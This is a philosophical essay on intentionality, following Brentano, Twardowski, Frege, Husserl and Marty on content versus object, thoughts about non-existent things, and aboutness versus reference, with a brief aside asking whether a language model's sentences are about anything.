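# Intentionality as the Fit Between a Mental State's Content and Its Object

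## Mental states, their contents and their objects

Intentionality is the feature by which a mental state is about something. A belief about the weather has it, and so does a fear of dogs, a memory of a grandmother or a wish for rain. The word comes from a Latin verb for aiming, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* uses the image of a mental bow with arrows for many targets. Intentionality has little to do with doing things on purpose. The belief that a shop has closed has it just as much as a plan to go there. Some mental states may lack it. McIntyre and Smith (1989), in *Theory of Intentionality*, mention depression and euphoria, which are not always about anything. Photographs and sentences are about things too, but in McIntyre and Smith's view only because people give them meaning.

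A woman at her desk believes, without looking up, that the cup beside her keyboard still has coffee in it. Her *attitude* is belief, though she could instead have hoped or worried that it did. The *content* is what her belief presents and how it presents it, in this case a cup with coffee in it, under the description "the one beside the keyboard". The *object* is the cup itself, which exists whether or not she is thinking about it. The *correctness condition* is what has to be the case for the belief to be correct, namely that there is coffee in this cup. The belief *fits* if that condition is met. If a colleague has drunk the coffee, her belief is wrong, but it is still about the same cup.

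A mental state's attitude, content and object can vary separately. Suppose a woman thinks there is coffee left in the cup on her desk. If she gets thirsty and starts to hope that there is coffee left, only her attitude changes. If she thinks of the cup as the one her sister gave her, the content is new but the object is the same. If a cleaner broke the cup last night and secretly replaced it with an identical one, she could report no difference in her thinking, even though a different cup is now on the desk.

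The content of a mental state is easy to confuse with its object, even though the distinction seems obvious. Franz Brentano, who brought intentionality into modern philosophy, confused the two, or at least wrote as if he did.

### Brentano's passage of 1874

In *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874), Franz Brentano looked for a mark that would separate mental phenomena from physical ones. He found it in what medieval philosophers had called "the intentional (or mental) inexistence of an object", which he also described as "reference to a content, direction toward an object". He added that every mental phenomenon has something in it as its object. In judgement one affirms or denies something, and in love one loves something. "Inexistence" is usually read as existing *in*, so that the thing thought of is somehow inside the thinking, though scholars still argue over whether Brentano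 was also referring to things that don't exist.

Michon, in *Twardowski on Content and Meaning*, sets out two ways to read the comma between "content" and "direction". On the traditional reading, it joins two wordings of a single idea, so having a content and being directed at an object are the same feature, and what a thought is about is inside the thought. This reading is supported by a note in the English edition of the *Psychology*, according to which Brentano uses the two words as synonyms. On the other reading, the comma separates two ideas, so a thought has something within it and also points at something, and there is no reason to assume that the two are identical.

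Fréchette, in *Brentano's Thesis (Revisited)*, argues that there are two properties here, but leaves open whether Brentano distinguished them. Part of his evidence is a 1905 letter in which Brentano told his former student Anton Marty that someone who thinks of a horse has a horse as object, not a "presented horse". This letter is poor evidence of what Brentano meant in 1874, thirty-one years earlier, especially since by 1905 he no longer believed in objects that exist only in the mind. But Fréchette also quotes an 1891 letter in which Brentano already complained that another student, Carl Stumpf, took "red" and "presented red" to be the same.

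Tănăsescu argues in *The Intentionality of Sensation and the Problem of Classification of Philosophical Sciences* that simple sensations are not directed toward objects at all. If Brentano equated having a content with being directed toward an object, this would leave sensations outside his definition of the mental, which he certainly did not want. He might avoid this result if he distinguished the two, since a sensation could then have a content without being directed toward anything.

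The distinction between content and object matters even more for denials. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed in the aether, a substance supposed to fill space and carry light. They were wrong, so the judgement "the aether does not exist" is true. In Brentano's theory, a judgement accepts or rejects an object, which is supplied by a *presentation*, the bare having of something in mind. It is then unclear what a person who denies the aether rejects. If she rejects something in her own mind, she is mistaken, because that thing exists. If she rejects something out in space, it seems that something must be there for her to reject. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kazimierz Twardowski*, Brentano's theory drew steady criticism over difficulties of this kind from 1889 onwards, from Christoph Sigwart and Wilhelm Windelband among others.

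### Twardowski's three differences

Kazimierz Twardowski, a student of Brentano, proposed a solution in *On the Content and Object of Presentations* (1894). He argued that every mental act has both a content and an object, and that the act is directed at the object. A person who denies that the aether exists is rejecting a physical, space-filling substance, which she presents to herself through a content in her mind. The content exists for as long as she is thinking, but the aether never existed, so the two cannot be the same thing.

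Twardowski had two more arguments for distinguishing content from object, one of which concerns properties. Pires (2019), in *Twardowski*, explains it with a golden mountain. Such a mountain is extended in space, consists of gold and is higher or lower than other mountains, while the content of a thought about it has none of these properties. A critic will object that there are no golden mountains to have them. Twardowski replied that an object can have properties without existing, which is hard to accept, but the argument works without that claim. Anything that counted as a golden mountain would have to take up space, and the content of the thought does not have to. The argument also works for the cup on the desk, which has a handle, although the belief about it has none.

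The remaining argument does not depend on objects that don't exist. It assumes the least of the three, and it is hard to see how anybody could resist it. The thought of Mozart's birthplace and the thought of the city on the site of the Roman town of Juvavum are both about Salzburg. But they have very different parts, as Twardowski pointed out in a passage that Pires quotes. The first involves a composer and his relation to his native city, the second involves Romans and an ancient fortified settlement, and neither includes the other's parts. Twardowski called such pairs *Wechselvorstellungen*, interchangeable presentations. If the content were the object, both thoughts would have the same content, because there is only one city.

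An object always has more features than the content of any mental state represents. One can think of a table without thinking about the shape of its legs, even though the legs have a shape. Twardowski used "part" in a very wide sense that covers qualities and relations as well as pieces. He held that any object has unlimited parts in this sense, while a mind can present only finitely many, and concluded that no presentation of anything is fully adequate.

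Twardowski thought people had confused a mental state's content with its object because the word "presented" is ambiguous, and he explained the ambiguity by comparing thought with painting. "A painted landscape" can mean a stretch of countryside that someone has painted, in which case "painted" adds a fact about the countryside. It can also mean the picture, which is not a landscape at all. Here "painted" changes what the noun stands for, much as "false" does in "false friend". Similarly, "presented object" can mean the thing in the world that someone is thinking of, or it can mean that thing *as it figures in the thought*, which is the content. Twardowski argued that when Brentano wrote of an object existing in the mind, he was describing the content and wrongly calling it the object.

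The comparison with a painting can mislead, because a museum visitor looks at the canvas, whereas Twardowski did not think that a thinker looks at a content. Hickerson (2005), in *Getting the Quasi-Picture*, shows that Twardowski rejected literal mental pictures as primitive psychology and described the content as the means through which a thinker has an object before her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Twardowski uses an arrow instead, which is a better model on this point. The object is what the arrow points at, and the content is whatever about the arrow makes it point there and nowhere else. Two thoughts of Salzburg with different contents are then two arrows pointing at the same city. Michon reads Twardowski as holding that the mind is directed at the content, but that is hard to reconcile with Twardowski's distinction between what one presents *in* a thought (its content)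 and what one presents *through* that content (its object).

### Where Frege and Husserl put the content

Two years before Twardowski's book, the German logician Gottlob Frege published a very similar-looking distinction, which he had reached through a puzzle about language. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are both names of the planet Venus. In the version of the puzzle in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on intentionality, a woman called Ava sees Hesperus shining and believes that it is. She does not believe that Phosphorus is shining, because she thinks that is the name of another planet. She is ignorant of some astronomy but not irrational. Frege's solution was that each name has both a referent and a *sense*, a way of presenting that referent, and that these two names have the same referent but different senses.

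Frege placed sense outside the individual mind and illustrated this with someone looking at the moon through a telescope. The moon corresponds to the referent, the image inside the telescope to the sense, and the image on the observer's retina to a person's private idea. The telescope's image is partial, since it depends on where the telescope stands, but several people could use it, whereas the retinal image belongs to one observer.

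For Twardowski, a thought's content is private, beginning and ending with one person's act of thinking. Yet it also determines what the thought is about, a role Frege reserved for sense, which people can share. If two people both believe that Mozart's birthplace is pretty, then strictly speaking they believe two contents that are alike, not a single shared one. It is then hard to say what they agree on, or what a third person would be denying if she found the place ugly. Frege also allowed that an expression can have a sense but no referent, and he doubted that "the celestial body most distant from the Earth" has a referent. Twardowski could not allow this, because in his theory every name names something, even if that thing does not exist.

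Edmund Husserl, another of Brentano's students, founded phenomenology, the study of experience from the point of view of the person having it. He observed that "the victor at Jena" and "the vanquished at Waterloo" both refer to Napoleon, but the first presents him as winning and the second as losing. Husserl applied the point to every sort of mental act, with or without words. He agreed with Frege that many people can share the same content. As McIntyre and Smith explain, he distinguished two things called content: the passing parts of one person's experience, which nobody else can have, and the structure that experience shares with others of its kind. He therefore thought Twardowski's distinction too coarse. In *§45 Presentational content*, Husserl wrote that in the logical sphere there are several things called "content" to distinguish from the named object.

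Husserl also disagreed with Twardowski about cases where the object doesn't exist. He held that when someone hallucinates a dagger, the experience has a content but no object, not even a dagger in the mind or a non-existent dagger. Later philosophers have mostly agreed with Frege and Husserl that people can share contents. When two people believe the same thing, the content is what they have in common.

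### A round square, and that cup

The distinction between content and object works for thoughts about Salzburg, but it may not work for all thoughts. Thoughts whose object could not possibly exist are one of two opposite kinds of hard case.

Someone can think of a round square, if only to say that there are none. The thought has a content, which is neither round nor square. Twardowski insisted that the thought also has an object. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes on his text identify his opponents as people who would allow a thought of a golden mountain to have an object, since a golden mountain could have existed, but would not allow a thought of a round square to have one. He argued roughly as follows. Suppose a student reasons about a figure with a complicated definition and finds out only at the tenth step that it is impossible. If impossible things cannot be objects of thought,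 her thought seems to have had an object for nine steps and lost it at the tenth, when only her knowledge changed. Something must also have the contradictory properties she discovered, and since the content does not have them, the object must.

This argument is ingenious but easy to answer. The student's thought never had an object. She supposed that it did, and at the tenth step she discovered that it didn't. She found a contradiction between the requirements in the definition, which can conflict even if nothing meets them. Twardowski could reply only by appealing to his principle that every name names something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, there are no non-circular arguments for the theory, which persuades those who already believe that there are no empty names.

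Giving every thought an object, even an impossible one, may also blur the line Twardowski wanted to draw between content and object. *Is the content-object distinction universally valid?* discusses the formal systems that followed the work of Alexius Meinong, another student of Brentano, who built a theory of non-existent objects. Some of these systems treat a non-existent object as nothing more than the set of features in its description, which makes the object of the thought look much like its content. It seems safer to say that the thought of a round square has a content and a correctness condition that nothing could meet, without assigning it an object.

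At the other end are thoughts tied as tightly as possible to a thing that exists. The woman at her desk looks up and thinks, *that cup is empty*. A list of what she takes the cup to be like (white, chipped, left of the lamp) does not determine which cup she is thinking of, because an identical cup could be standing left of an identical lamp in the next office. Her thought would still be about the cup she is looking at, even if her list had mistakes in it and the other cup matched it better.

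McIntyre and Smith draw on Husserl for an answer. He divided the content of such a perception into a part that picks out the object and a part that ascribes properties to it. They suggest that the first part is in effect the bare sense of "this", which points to the object without describing it. Husserl's theory allows for a person who walks around what she takes to be a tree and discovers that it is a stage prop. She has been seeing the same object all along, even though nearly everything she believed about it was false.

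As McIntyre and Smith admit, Husserl does not explain how a bare "this" refers to one particular object. Part of the explanation surely lies outside the thought, in the fact that this cup and no other is in front of the thinker. Some philosophers go further in their accounts of *singular thoughts*, which are thoughts about a particular thing such as this cup. On one view, no one could have such a thought if the thing did not exist, and some hold that the thing is literally part of the thought.

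Taieb (2017), in *Intentionality and Reference*, describes someone who hallucinates a cup of coffee on the desk. To that person, everything seems as it would if the cup were there. Husserl would say that the content is the same with or without the cup. Someone who holds that the cup is part of the thought has to say that the person only seems to have a thought of the form "that cup is empty". Intuitions differ, and the example alone does not settle the disagreement. But even those who side with Husserl have to admit that when there are two identical cups, how things seem to the thinker does not settle which one she means. Content and object are still distinct, since a cup, unlike a thought, can be washed. But the cup example casts doubt on the idea that a content, taken by itself, always determines its object.

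### Is content one thing too many?

A practical person may ask why we need a third thing, the content of a mental state, between a woman and the cup her mental state is about.

Many philosophers before Husserl held that the mind deals directly only with its own ideas, which were supposed to connect it with the world. According to McIntyre and Smith, this view led instead either to George Berkeley's position that only minds and ideas exist, or to David Hume's that we could never know whether anything else does. Husserl also noticed that the view leads to a regress. If a thought can be about a cup only by first being about an inner item that represents the cup, we must also explain how the thought can be about the inner item. If that requires another inner item, the regress never ends. If it does not, then a thought can be about something without an intermediary, and it might as well have been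 about the cup from the start.

These objections refute the view that thoughts are about their contents, but not the view that thoughts have contents. Hickerson distinguishes two kinds of theory. On the first, the mind perceives a stand-in for the object. On the second, the content is only the means of perceiving the object itself. He places Twardowski with the second. On that view, the woman's belief is about the cup and nothing else. Its content is not a third thing between her and the cup, just as an arrow's direction is not a third thing between the bow and the target.

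We cannot leave out content and describe only the woman, the cup and a relation between them, as McIntyre and Smith's example of Oedipus shows. Oedipus married the queen, and the queen was his mother, so he married his mother. That inference is sound, and his tragedy depends on it. But he wanted to marry the queen, and it does not follow that he wanted to marry his mother. Since the queen and his mother were the same person, the difference must lie in how he thought of her. Any theory that accounts for that difference includes content, under whatever name. The hallucinated cup raises the same problem, because there is no cup to stand in the relation.

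Twardowski's account of content is more open to objection. Husserl called such content a "psychological fiction", meaning that nobody who attends to experience will find it there. Hickerson adapts Husserl's illustration, in which three people think of the White House Christmas tree of 2001. One pictures a linden, which is the wrong sort of tree, another pictures a fir, and the third pictures nothing and only runs the words through his head. All three are nevertheless thinking of the same tree. The object of a thought is therefore not fixed by the images or words that pass through the mind, and still less by their resemblance to the object.

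Hickerson thinks Twardowski could have accepted part of this criticism, since he already allowed that many contents can have the same object. Hickerson adds that Husserl may have unfairly read Twardowski as believing in literal pictures. The more serious problem is that Twardowski wanted one item to be both part of the stream of consciousness and what determines the object of the thought, and the example suggests that no one item does both. His own theory suggests a way to do without such an item. He held that the act of thinking can cause things and have causes, while the content can do neither. Something with no causes or effects is easier to accept as a feature of the thinking than as an additional thing in the mind.

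### Sentences without an obvious speaker

When a person says that Mozart was born in Salzburg, they normally express a belief, which has a content and an object, and philosophers from Twardowski to McIntyre and Smith have traced what the words are about to mental states of that kind. A *language model* produces the same sentence differently. It is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, and it processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Its developers first train it on an enormous quantity of text. For each stretch of text, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and an automatic procedure slightly adjusts the numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable. To write, the model computes these probabilities, a program selects a token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats.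 The developers usually then train the model further by having people, other models or automatic checks judge its answers, and the procedure makes answers like the better ones more likely. If asked where Mozart was born, such a model will very probably name the right city. It is much harder to say whether its sentence is about Salzburg in the way the person's is, or only because a reader takes it that way.

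## Being about something and being related to something that exists

A woman who thinks of her cat seems to stand in some relation to the cat, much as she does when she strokes it. If she thinks of a centaur, there is nothing for her to be related to. Yet thinking of a cat and thinking of a centaur look like the same sort of activity. The difficulty comes from three claims, each of which is plausible on its own:

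1. Thought puts people in touch with a world that exists independently of them, so a thought's being about something is a relation between the thinker and that thing.
2. A relation between two things holds only if both exist. Nobody can stroke a cat that isn't there.
3. People often think about things that don't exist.

The second and third claims together imply that aboutness is not always a relation, which contradicts the first. Taieb quotes the philosopher John Haldane's two reasons for keeping the first claim: the grammar of "thinks of" is relational, and without a relation it is hard to see how thought could engage with a real world.

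Taieb proposes that the first claim conflates being about something with referring to it. A thought can be *about* something whether or not that thing exists, but it *refers* only if it is related to an existing thing that it is about. If only reference has to be a relation, our thoughts can still connect us to the world, and we can still think about centaurs. Taieb finds this distinction in Brentano, who changed his mind about aboutness several times but, from 1904 on, repeatedly distinguished it from reference.

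### Brentano's changes of mind

On the traditional reading, Brentano at first treated aboutness as a relation to an *immanent object*, which exists in the mind. Someone who thinks of a centaur is related to a centaur in her mind, even though there are none outside it. In his lectures he called such objects "unreal", meaning that they exist but can neither cause anything nor be affected by anything. This view accounts for thoughts about centaurs, but it implies that a thought about a cat is about something that, unlike a real cat, cannot scratch. Brentano himself later objected that a man who promises to marry would be promising to marry an object in his mind, yet he would keep his word by marrying a real person.

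*The Road to ideelle Verähnlichung* (Cesalli and Taieb 2012) sets out further objections from Marty, who accepted immanent objects for years before he rejected them. One is the reverse of the problem about denying the aether. If a judgement were about its immanent object, anyone who judged that centaurs exist would be right. Marty also argued that the immanent object could not lead the mind to the real one, because an unreal cat shares nothing with a real cat except the name.

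Scholars dispute whether Brentano ever held this theory, and his 1905 letter about the horse gives some reason to doubt it. A minority, including Werner Sauer, Mauro Antonelli and Fréchette, think the "presented horse" was never the object of the thought, only something a thinker notices in being aware of her own thinking. In the *Psychology* Brentano wrote that the concept of sound is not a relative concept, which suggests that people hear sounds and not heard-sounds. But in lectures of 1890–91 he described the mental act as directed at its own correlate, which supports the traditional reading. Cesalli and Taieb propose a compromise in which the thinker reaches the object by means of the correlate, much as in Twardowski's theory, but they admit that some passages do not fit this reading. Fisette, in *Brentano on Presenting Something as an Intentional Object*, also argues for a content that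 mediates between act and object. Kriegel (2016), in *Brentano's Mature Theory of Intentionality*, notes that the famous 1874 passage is 97 words long in German and compatible with several theories, and that Brentano may not yet have worked out which of them he held. This seems right, given how hard it has been to extract any one theory from the passage.

In November 1893 Brentano told Marty that he meant to get rid of unreal entities. He was still hesitating in January 1903 but had stopped by September. From about 1904 he held that only concrete individual things exist, a doctrine called *reism*. This ruled out a centaur that exists in the mind, so thinking of a centaur could no longer be a relation between the thinker and something that exists.

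Brentano published his answer in 1911, in an appendix to a new edition of part of the *Psychology*. He wrote that a person who thinks must exist, but what she thinks of need not, so thinking of something is perhaps not a relation but only "relation-like". He supported this with ordinary statements of relation. Someone who says that three is less than a trillion means that *if* there were a group of three and a group of a trillion, the first would be smaller, not that a relation actually exists between two things. Kriegel's example is "Hobbits are cuter than dragons", which is true, if at all, only in the sense that hobbits would be cuter if both existed.

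Statements about thinking do not work this way. "Jimmy is thinking of Bigfoot" does not mean that Jimmy would be thinking of Bigfoot if Bigfoot existed. Jimmy is thinking of him now. Kriegel reconstructs Brentano's argument from this contrast:

- If a statement of relation is true as it stands, with no hidden "if", then all the names of particular things in it refer to something.
- A statement about what someone is thinking can be true as it stands even though such a name in it refers to nothing.
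- Statements about what someone is thinking are therefore not statements of relation.

In that case, thinking of dragons is a condition of the thinker, like having a headache. It looks like a relation because people have no good way to describe the condition without mentioning what the thought is about. Brentano compared it with thinking of someone who loves flowers. To do that, you must also think of flowers, but only as a way of describing the person.

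Near the end of his life, Brentano apparently changed his mind again. In texts of 1915 and 1916, he allowed relations with only one existing term, so that a thought of a centaur is a relation to a centaur even though there is no centaur anywhere, not even in the mind. Taieb thinks this is contradictory. Kriegel compares it to saying that something weighs a kilogram when there is no thing that weighs a kilogram. He suspects Brentano was only trying the idea out, since he never published it.

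The idea still has defenders. Tanesini quotes Shaun Gallagher and Dan Zahavi, who describe intentionality as a special "relation" that can hold even if the object does not exist, and she is unsure what this means. According to the notes to Taieb's *Introduction* (2018), Anthony Kenny looked for an ordinary precedent in relations of time. A woman alive today lives later than Napoleon, although Napoleon no longer exists. But this precedent does not cover centaurs, which never existed, as Napoleon once did. Anyone who calls the centaur case a "relation" has given up the second of the three claims and must explain what the word still means.

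### One relation or two

None of these theories explains what is different when the thing a person thinks of does exist. Brentano treated that question separately, writing in 1904 that if the object exists, there is also a relation between it and the thinker, which one could call a similarity "in a peculiarly modified sense". In a manuscript of 1908 he considered someone thinking of the god Jupiter. If Jupiter existed, he and the thinker would stand in a kind of correspondence that depends on what each of them is like. This correspondence would be distinct from the "psychic relation" of thinking of him. Brentano repeated the point in a 1916 letter to Oskar Kraus, a pupil of Marty, writing that when the object exists, "a second relation is added" and the first does not turn into a different one.

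A relation of this kind can begin or end without any change in the thinker. Brentano described such a case in 1915, in which a man goes on judging exactly as before but is no longer in agreement with his object because the object has changed.

Brentano said very little about what sort of similarity he had in mind, and Taieb finds no mention of mental pictures. In the known texts, Brentano clearly separates reference from aboutness but hardly says what reference is. Much of what he left in manuscript remains unknown, so more may come to light.

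Marty tried to explain intentionality with a single relation. In 1901 he had told Husserl that if one term of a relation exists then so must the other, and that an immanent object must therefore exist whenever somebody thinks of something. Husserl replied that what a person presents to herself is whatever a matching perception *would* show her. Cesalli and Taieb believe that this "would" gave Marty a way to avoid that conclusion. By March 1906 he had a new theory without immanent objects, and he published it in 1908.

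On the new theory, thinking of something makes the thinker "ideally", meaning mentally, similar to it. Suppose someone thinks of Socrates while he is alive and again a year later, when he is dead. The similarity is actual the first time but merely possible the second, in that it would hold if Socrates existed. Both times she is thinking of Socrates and nobody else, because her thinking has a feature that suits it to him alone. Marty compared this to a good portrait, which remains a likeness after the sitter dies.

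Marty also distinguished ideal similarity from the ordinary kind. Two yellow houses resemble each other to some degree, and each resembles the other in the same way, whereas ideal similarity has no real degrees and one side of it must always be a mind. Things that are ordinarily similar have equal parts or belong to neighbouring species of one kind, but a thought of Socrates and Socrates himself do neither. For Marty, ordinary similarity is also negative, since it consists in not being too different, while ideal similarity is positive. Cesalli and Taieb think that this account explains what it is for a mind to be linked to an object. That seems generous, because without degrees, common parts or common kinds, calling the link "similarity" explains little more than calling it "aboutness".

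Marty's theory has the advantage of being simpler. Brentano holds that a thought of an existing cat involves both aboutness and a relation of similarity. Marty posits only the similarity, which the cat's existence makes actual rather than merely possible.

### The cup that isn't there

Taieb argues that Marty's economy is a mistake, and his argument depends on the example of a hallucinated cup of coffee. Suppose a man hallucinates a cup of coffee on his desk on Monday and sees a real one there on Tuesday, and everything seems the same to him both times. In Brentano's terms, both experiences are about a cup of coffee, but only Tuesday's refers to one.

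On Marty's theory the similarity is merely possible on Monday and actual on Tuesday. Marty also wrote that every consciousness *is* an actual or possible similarity to something. Taieb infers that, on this theory, the man's consciousness must differ between the two days from the man's own point of view. But it doesn't, so the theory must be wrong.

Taieb grants that Marty could defend himself by distinguishing, as he sometimes did, between an underlying mental process and a relation that depends on it. If the process alone makes the experience about a cup, the process can be the same on both days and only the relation differs. Taieb replies that this defence turns Marty's theory into Brentano's, because it separates aboutness from reference.

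The defence is stronger than Taieb makes it sound. Taieb cites a posthumous book for it, but Marty also drew the distinction in the 1908 book. In passages that Cesalli and Taieb translate, Marty wrote that only the process of presenting really exists in the thinker, and that the similarity is a consequence of this process. On that account, the change between Monday and Tuesday is on the desk, and nothing in the man need change. Marty and Brentano then disagree mostly about which of two things should be called "intentionality", and Taieb's argument works only against a version of the theory that Marty may not have held.

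### Can two experiences seem the same and be different?

Taieb also assumes that a person could notice any difference in their own consciousness. Without this assumption, Marty could accept that the experiences on Monday and Tuesday differ in structure but say that the man cannot notice the difference.

*Naive realists* deny the assumption. They hold that when someone sees a cup, the cup is part of her experience as well as its cause. A hallucination has no such part, so it is a different kind of experience, however similar it seems. Many naive realists are also *disjunctivists*, named after "disjunction", the logician's word for an "either-or". When it seems to the man that there is a cup in front of him, either he is seeing a cup or it only seems to him that he is. Disjunctivists hold that these are two kinds of state, and that seeing is not a hallucination-like state with a real cup added.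 They can agree that he can't tell the two apart. J. L. Austin, the Oxford philosopher, pointed out that a bar of soap can look just like a lemon, but nobody concludes that soap and lemons are the same kind of thing.

The usual reply is to imagine a scientist who produces in the man on Monday exactly the brain activity that the real cup produces on Tuesday. If this activity is enough for everything that goes on in the hallucination, then all of that also goes on when he sees the cup on Tuesday, and it already accounts for how things seem to him. The cup then appears to add nothing to the explanation. Some disjunctivists answer that there is nothing more to the hallucination than the man's inability to tell it from seeing a cup, so there is no further shared state to make the cup redundant. This answer is consistent, but it implies that the hallucination is about coffee only because the man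 cannot tell it from seeing coffee. Many people would expect the reverse, that he cannot tell the two apart because both present coffee to him.

Those who believe in *phenomenal intentionality* explain it in this second way. A state's phenomenal character, or *phenomenology*, is what it is like to be in it. Many philosophers had treated this as separate from aboutness, so that pains and itches have a feel, and beliefs are about things. Horgan and Tienson (2002) rejected the separation. *Phenomenology and Perceptual Content* (2019) quotes their argument for a kind of intentionality that is "constitutively determined by phenomenology alone". "Constitutively" means that a state has its aboutness *in virtue of* what it is like, and not just because a law of nature connects the two. If hallucinating the cup is like seeing it, with no difference in phenomenology, the two experiences share their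 aboutness, and the cup's existence affects only reference. Taieb notes that Horgan and Tienson also distinguished aboutness from reference. Kriegel (2013) finds it plausible that for Brentano and most of his school, phenomenal intentionality was the only kind.

A naive realist can object that seeing a lemon feels like being in contact with a lemon, not like being in some inner condition. Kriegel grants this, but suggests that the feeling of being connected to the lemon is part of the experience and, like any feeling, may be mistaken. Someone can feel connected to a lemon without being connected to one, so the feeling is no evidence that the experience consists in a relation.

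This removes one argument for naive realism, but it does not refute the disjunctivist. Phenomenal intentionality gives the man's two experiences the same aboutness only if they have the same phenomenology, and a disjunctivist who counts the cup as part of what Tuesday's experience is like will deny that they do. Bailey and Richards (2013) criticize the theory on other grounds in *Horgan and Tienson on phenomenology and intentionality*. They argue that Horgan and Tienson have not shown that phenomenology and aboutness vary together in the way the theory requires, and that outside perception there is reason to doubt that phenomenology determines aboutness at all. Even if the two did vary together, this would not show which depends on the other.

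It is also unclear how much content phenomenology could determine. One of Horgan and Tienson's examples is seeing that a picture is hanging crooked. A philosopher's blog post, *Horgan and Tienson on Phenomenology and Intentionality*, raises the question of whether this experience represents that *the* picture is crooked or only that *some* picture is. As with the two identical cups, how things seem does not settle which picture the experience is about, so phenomenology alone yields at most "some picture".

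The distinction between aboutness and reference does not depend on hallucinations. Jimmy's thought is about Bigfoot even though it refers to nothing. A disjunctivist can accept this and still deny that *seeing* could ever be like that, because nobody sees a cup that isn't there. Thoughts about Bigfoot are therefore better evidence for Brentano's distinction than the hallucinated cup is, though they leave open whether seeing is an exception.

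### Thinking dragon-ly

If thinking of dragons is not a relation to dragons, we should be able to describe it in words that do not sound relational. Someone who smiles a sad smile is smiling sadly, and is not related to a second thing, the smile. *Adverbialists* say that, similarly, a person who thinks of dragons is thinking "dragon-ly". The adverb describes how she is thinking, so the dragons need not exist. Many scholars have read Brentano's view of 1911 this way, although he used no such adverbs himself. Kriegel reads him as closer to calling her "a dragon-thinker", a thinker of a particular kind.

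The best-known objection is the *many-property problem*, which Frank Jackson raised against adverbial theories of perception. It arises when somebody thinks of more than one thing with more than one feature. Suppose Ann imagines a red cup beside a blue plate, and Ben imagines a blue cup beside a red plate. An adverbialist might say that Ann is imagining redly, cup-ly, bluely and plate-ly, but the same description fits Ben. The four adverbs all modify the one activity of imagining, and nothing in them connects red with the cup rather than the plate. If there were imagined objects, Ann's cup would be red and Ben's would be blue, but adverbialists can't draw this distinction because they don't posit such objects.

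The adverbialist can answer by fusing the adverbs. Ann imagines "red-cup-ly" and "blue-plate-ly", whereas Ben imagines "blue-cup-ly" and "red-plate-ly". This distinguishes them, but if the new adverbs are single units, "cup" contributes no meaning to "red-cup-ly", just as "apple" contributes none to "pineapple". The adverbialist can then no longer infer that Ann is imagining a cup from the fact that she is imagining a red cup, though this plainly follows. It is also hard to say what Ann and Ben have in common, since both are imagining a cup and a plate.

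The problem remains if we speak of thinkers instead of ways of thinking. Kriegel considers someone who visualises a dragon, someone who visualises a unicorn and someone who sees a horse. The first two are more like each other than like the third, presumably because both are visualising. Anyone who understands "dragon-visualiser" and "horse-seer" can also work out what a horse-visualiser is. Neither fact makes sense if these expressions have no parts.

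Kriegel has two replies. His reply about the inferences uses an analogy with strawberries. The word "strawberry" does not by itself imply that a strawberry is a berry (a pineapple is not an apple), but the inference is good once we add that strawberries are a species of berry. Likewise, we can add that dragon-thinkers are a species of thinker. This works for individual cases, but Ann can imagine a cup of any colour, pattern and size. People who have never come across a particular combination still draw the right conclusion at once, and they do not seem to need a new premise each time.

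Kriegel's other reply uses Brentano's theory of parts. Brentano held that some parts can be separated, while others can only be told apart in thought. For example, one can speak of the left half of an unsplittable particle, or of a blue dot's colour and position, though Brentano thought that the colour and position could not exist without each other. Kriegel suggests that visualising a dragon likewise has a visualising aspect and a dragon aspect, which a thinker can distinguish and recombine even though they are not separate things. He calls the suggestion speculative.

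This is probably the best reply available, but the evidence that Brentano would have given it is weak. The passage Kriegel cites comes from the lectures on descriptive psychology, in which Brentano still treated intentionality as a relation with two correlates, one real and the other unreal. By 1911 he had rejected the unreal correlate. An adverbialist who gives this reply also concedes a good deal to the critic. To distinguish Ann's imagining from Ben's, the adverbialist has to say that the red belongs with the cup, not just that Ann's imagining has a red aspect, a cup aspect, a blue aspect and a plate aspect. The adverbialist therefore still needs a content with this structure, even if there is no cup for Ann to be related to.

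## Truth, likeness and fulfilment as kinds of fit

Ann can be wrong if she believes that there is a red cup beside a blue plate on the kitchen table, but not if she merely imagines a red cup beside a blue plate. Her belief fits if the cup and plate are there, and not otherwise. It is harder to say what this fit is. Many philosophers have thought of it as a likeness between the thought and the thing, while others have treated it simply as truth, which a belief has or lacks. Husserl described an experience in which a thing appears just as one had thought of it.

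### Likeness

In the medieval formula *veritas est adaequatio rei et intellectus*, truth is the adequation, or agreement, of thing and intellect. Taieb explains the theory behind it, which Thomas Aquinas held, as the view that truth is a similarity between judgements and reality. The theory goes back to Aristotle, who held, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Brentano’s Theory of Judgement* (2000), that people judge truly when they combine in thought what is combined in reality and separate in thought what is separate in reality. Someone who judges that Plato is not foolish separates Plato from foolishness, and she is right if Plato lacks it. Her thought then has the same arrangement as the thing, so "likeness" seems a natural word.

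But likeness runs in both directions and fit does not. If a belief resembles a cup, the cup resembles the belief just as much, yet nobody would call the cup true of the belief. When a colleague drinks the coffee, the belief becomes wrong and the cup does not. Likeness is also cheap, because any two things are alike in some way. The belief and the cup are in the same building, and neither is a prime number. Two cups from one factory are far more alike than any cup and any thought, but neither cup is a truth about the other. A defender of likeness can reply that only some respects count, namely those in which the belief presents the cup. That is sensible, but it explains the likeness by means of the belief's content, when the likeness was supposed to do the explaining. (Structural correspondence, which matches relations among mental states with relations among things, is a stricter proposal.)

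Brentano objected that "there are no centaurs" is true although nothing in the world resembles it. One could say that it resembles a state of affairs, the non-existence of centaurs, but Taieb reports that Brentano did not accept such things. Brandl, in *Truth in Brentano*, gives a good reason not to. Suppose a man judges, rightly, that there are no three-legged humans and, wrongly, that there are no three-legged tables. If every judgement automatically has a correlate, as "left of" has "right of", then both of his judgements have one, so having a correlate can't explain why only the first is true. A believer in states of affairs will answer that only the first non-existence obtains, but it is hard to explain what "obtains" means without saying that it is true that there are no three-legged humans.

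Brentano thought that even "there are cups" was a problem for the classical theory, which requires two things for the mind to combine. He argued that anyone who accepts a combination also accepts each of its elements. If judging that a cup exists meant accepting a combination of *cup* and *existence*, it would include accepting the cup. But accepting the cup already commits someone to its existence, so the second element adds nothing. He concluded that to judge is to accept or reject something, which need not be a combination. John Stuart Mill wrote to Brentano that he could not see how this would work. In Mill's view, anyone who believes in an elephant is simply believing that one exists, and that is a fact with two terms. They disagreed about whether an object or a fact makes the belief correct, but the centaurs are a problem for likeness on either view.

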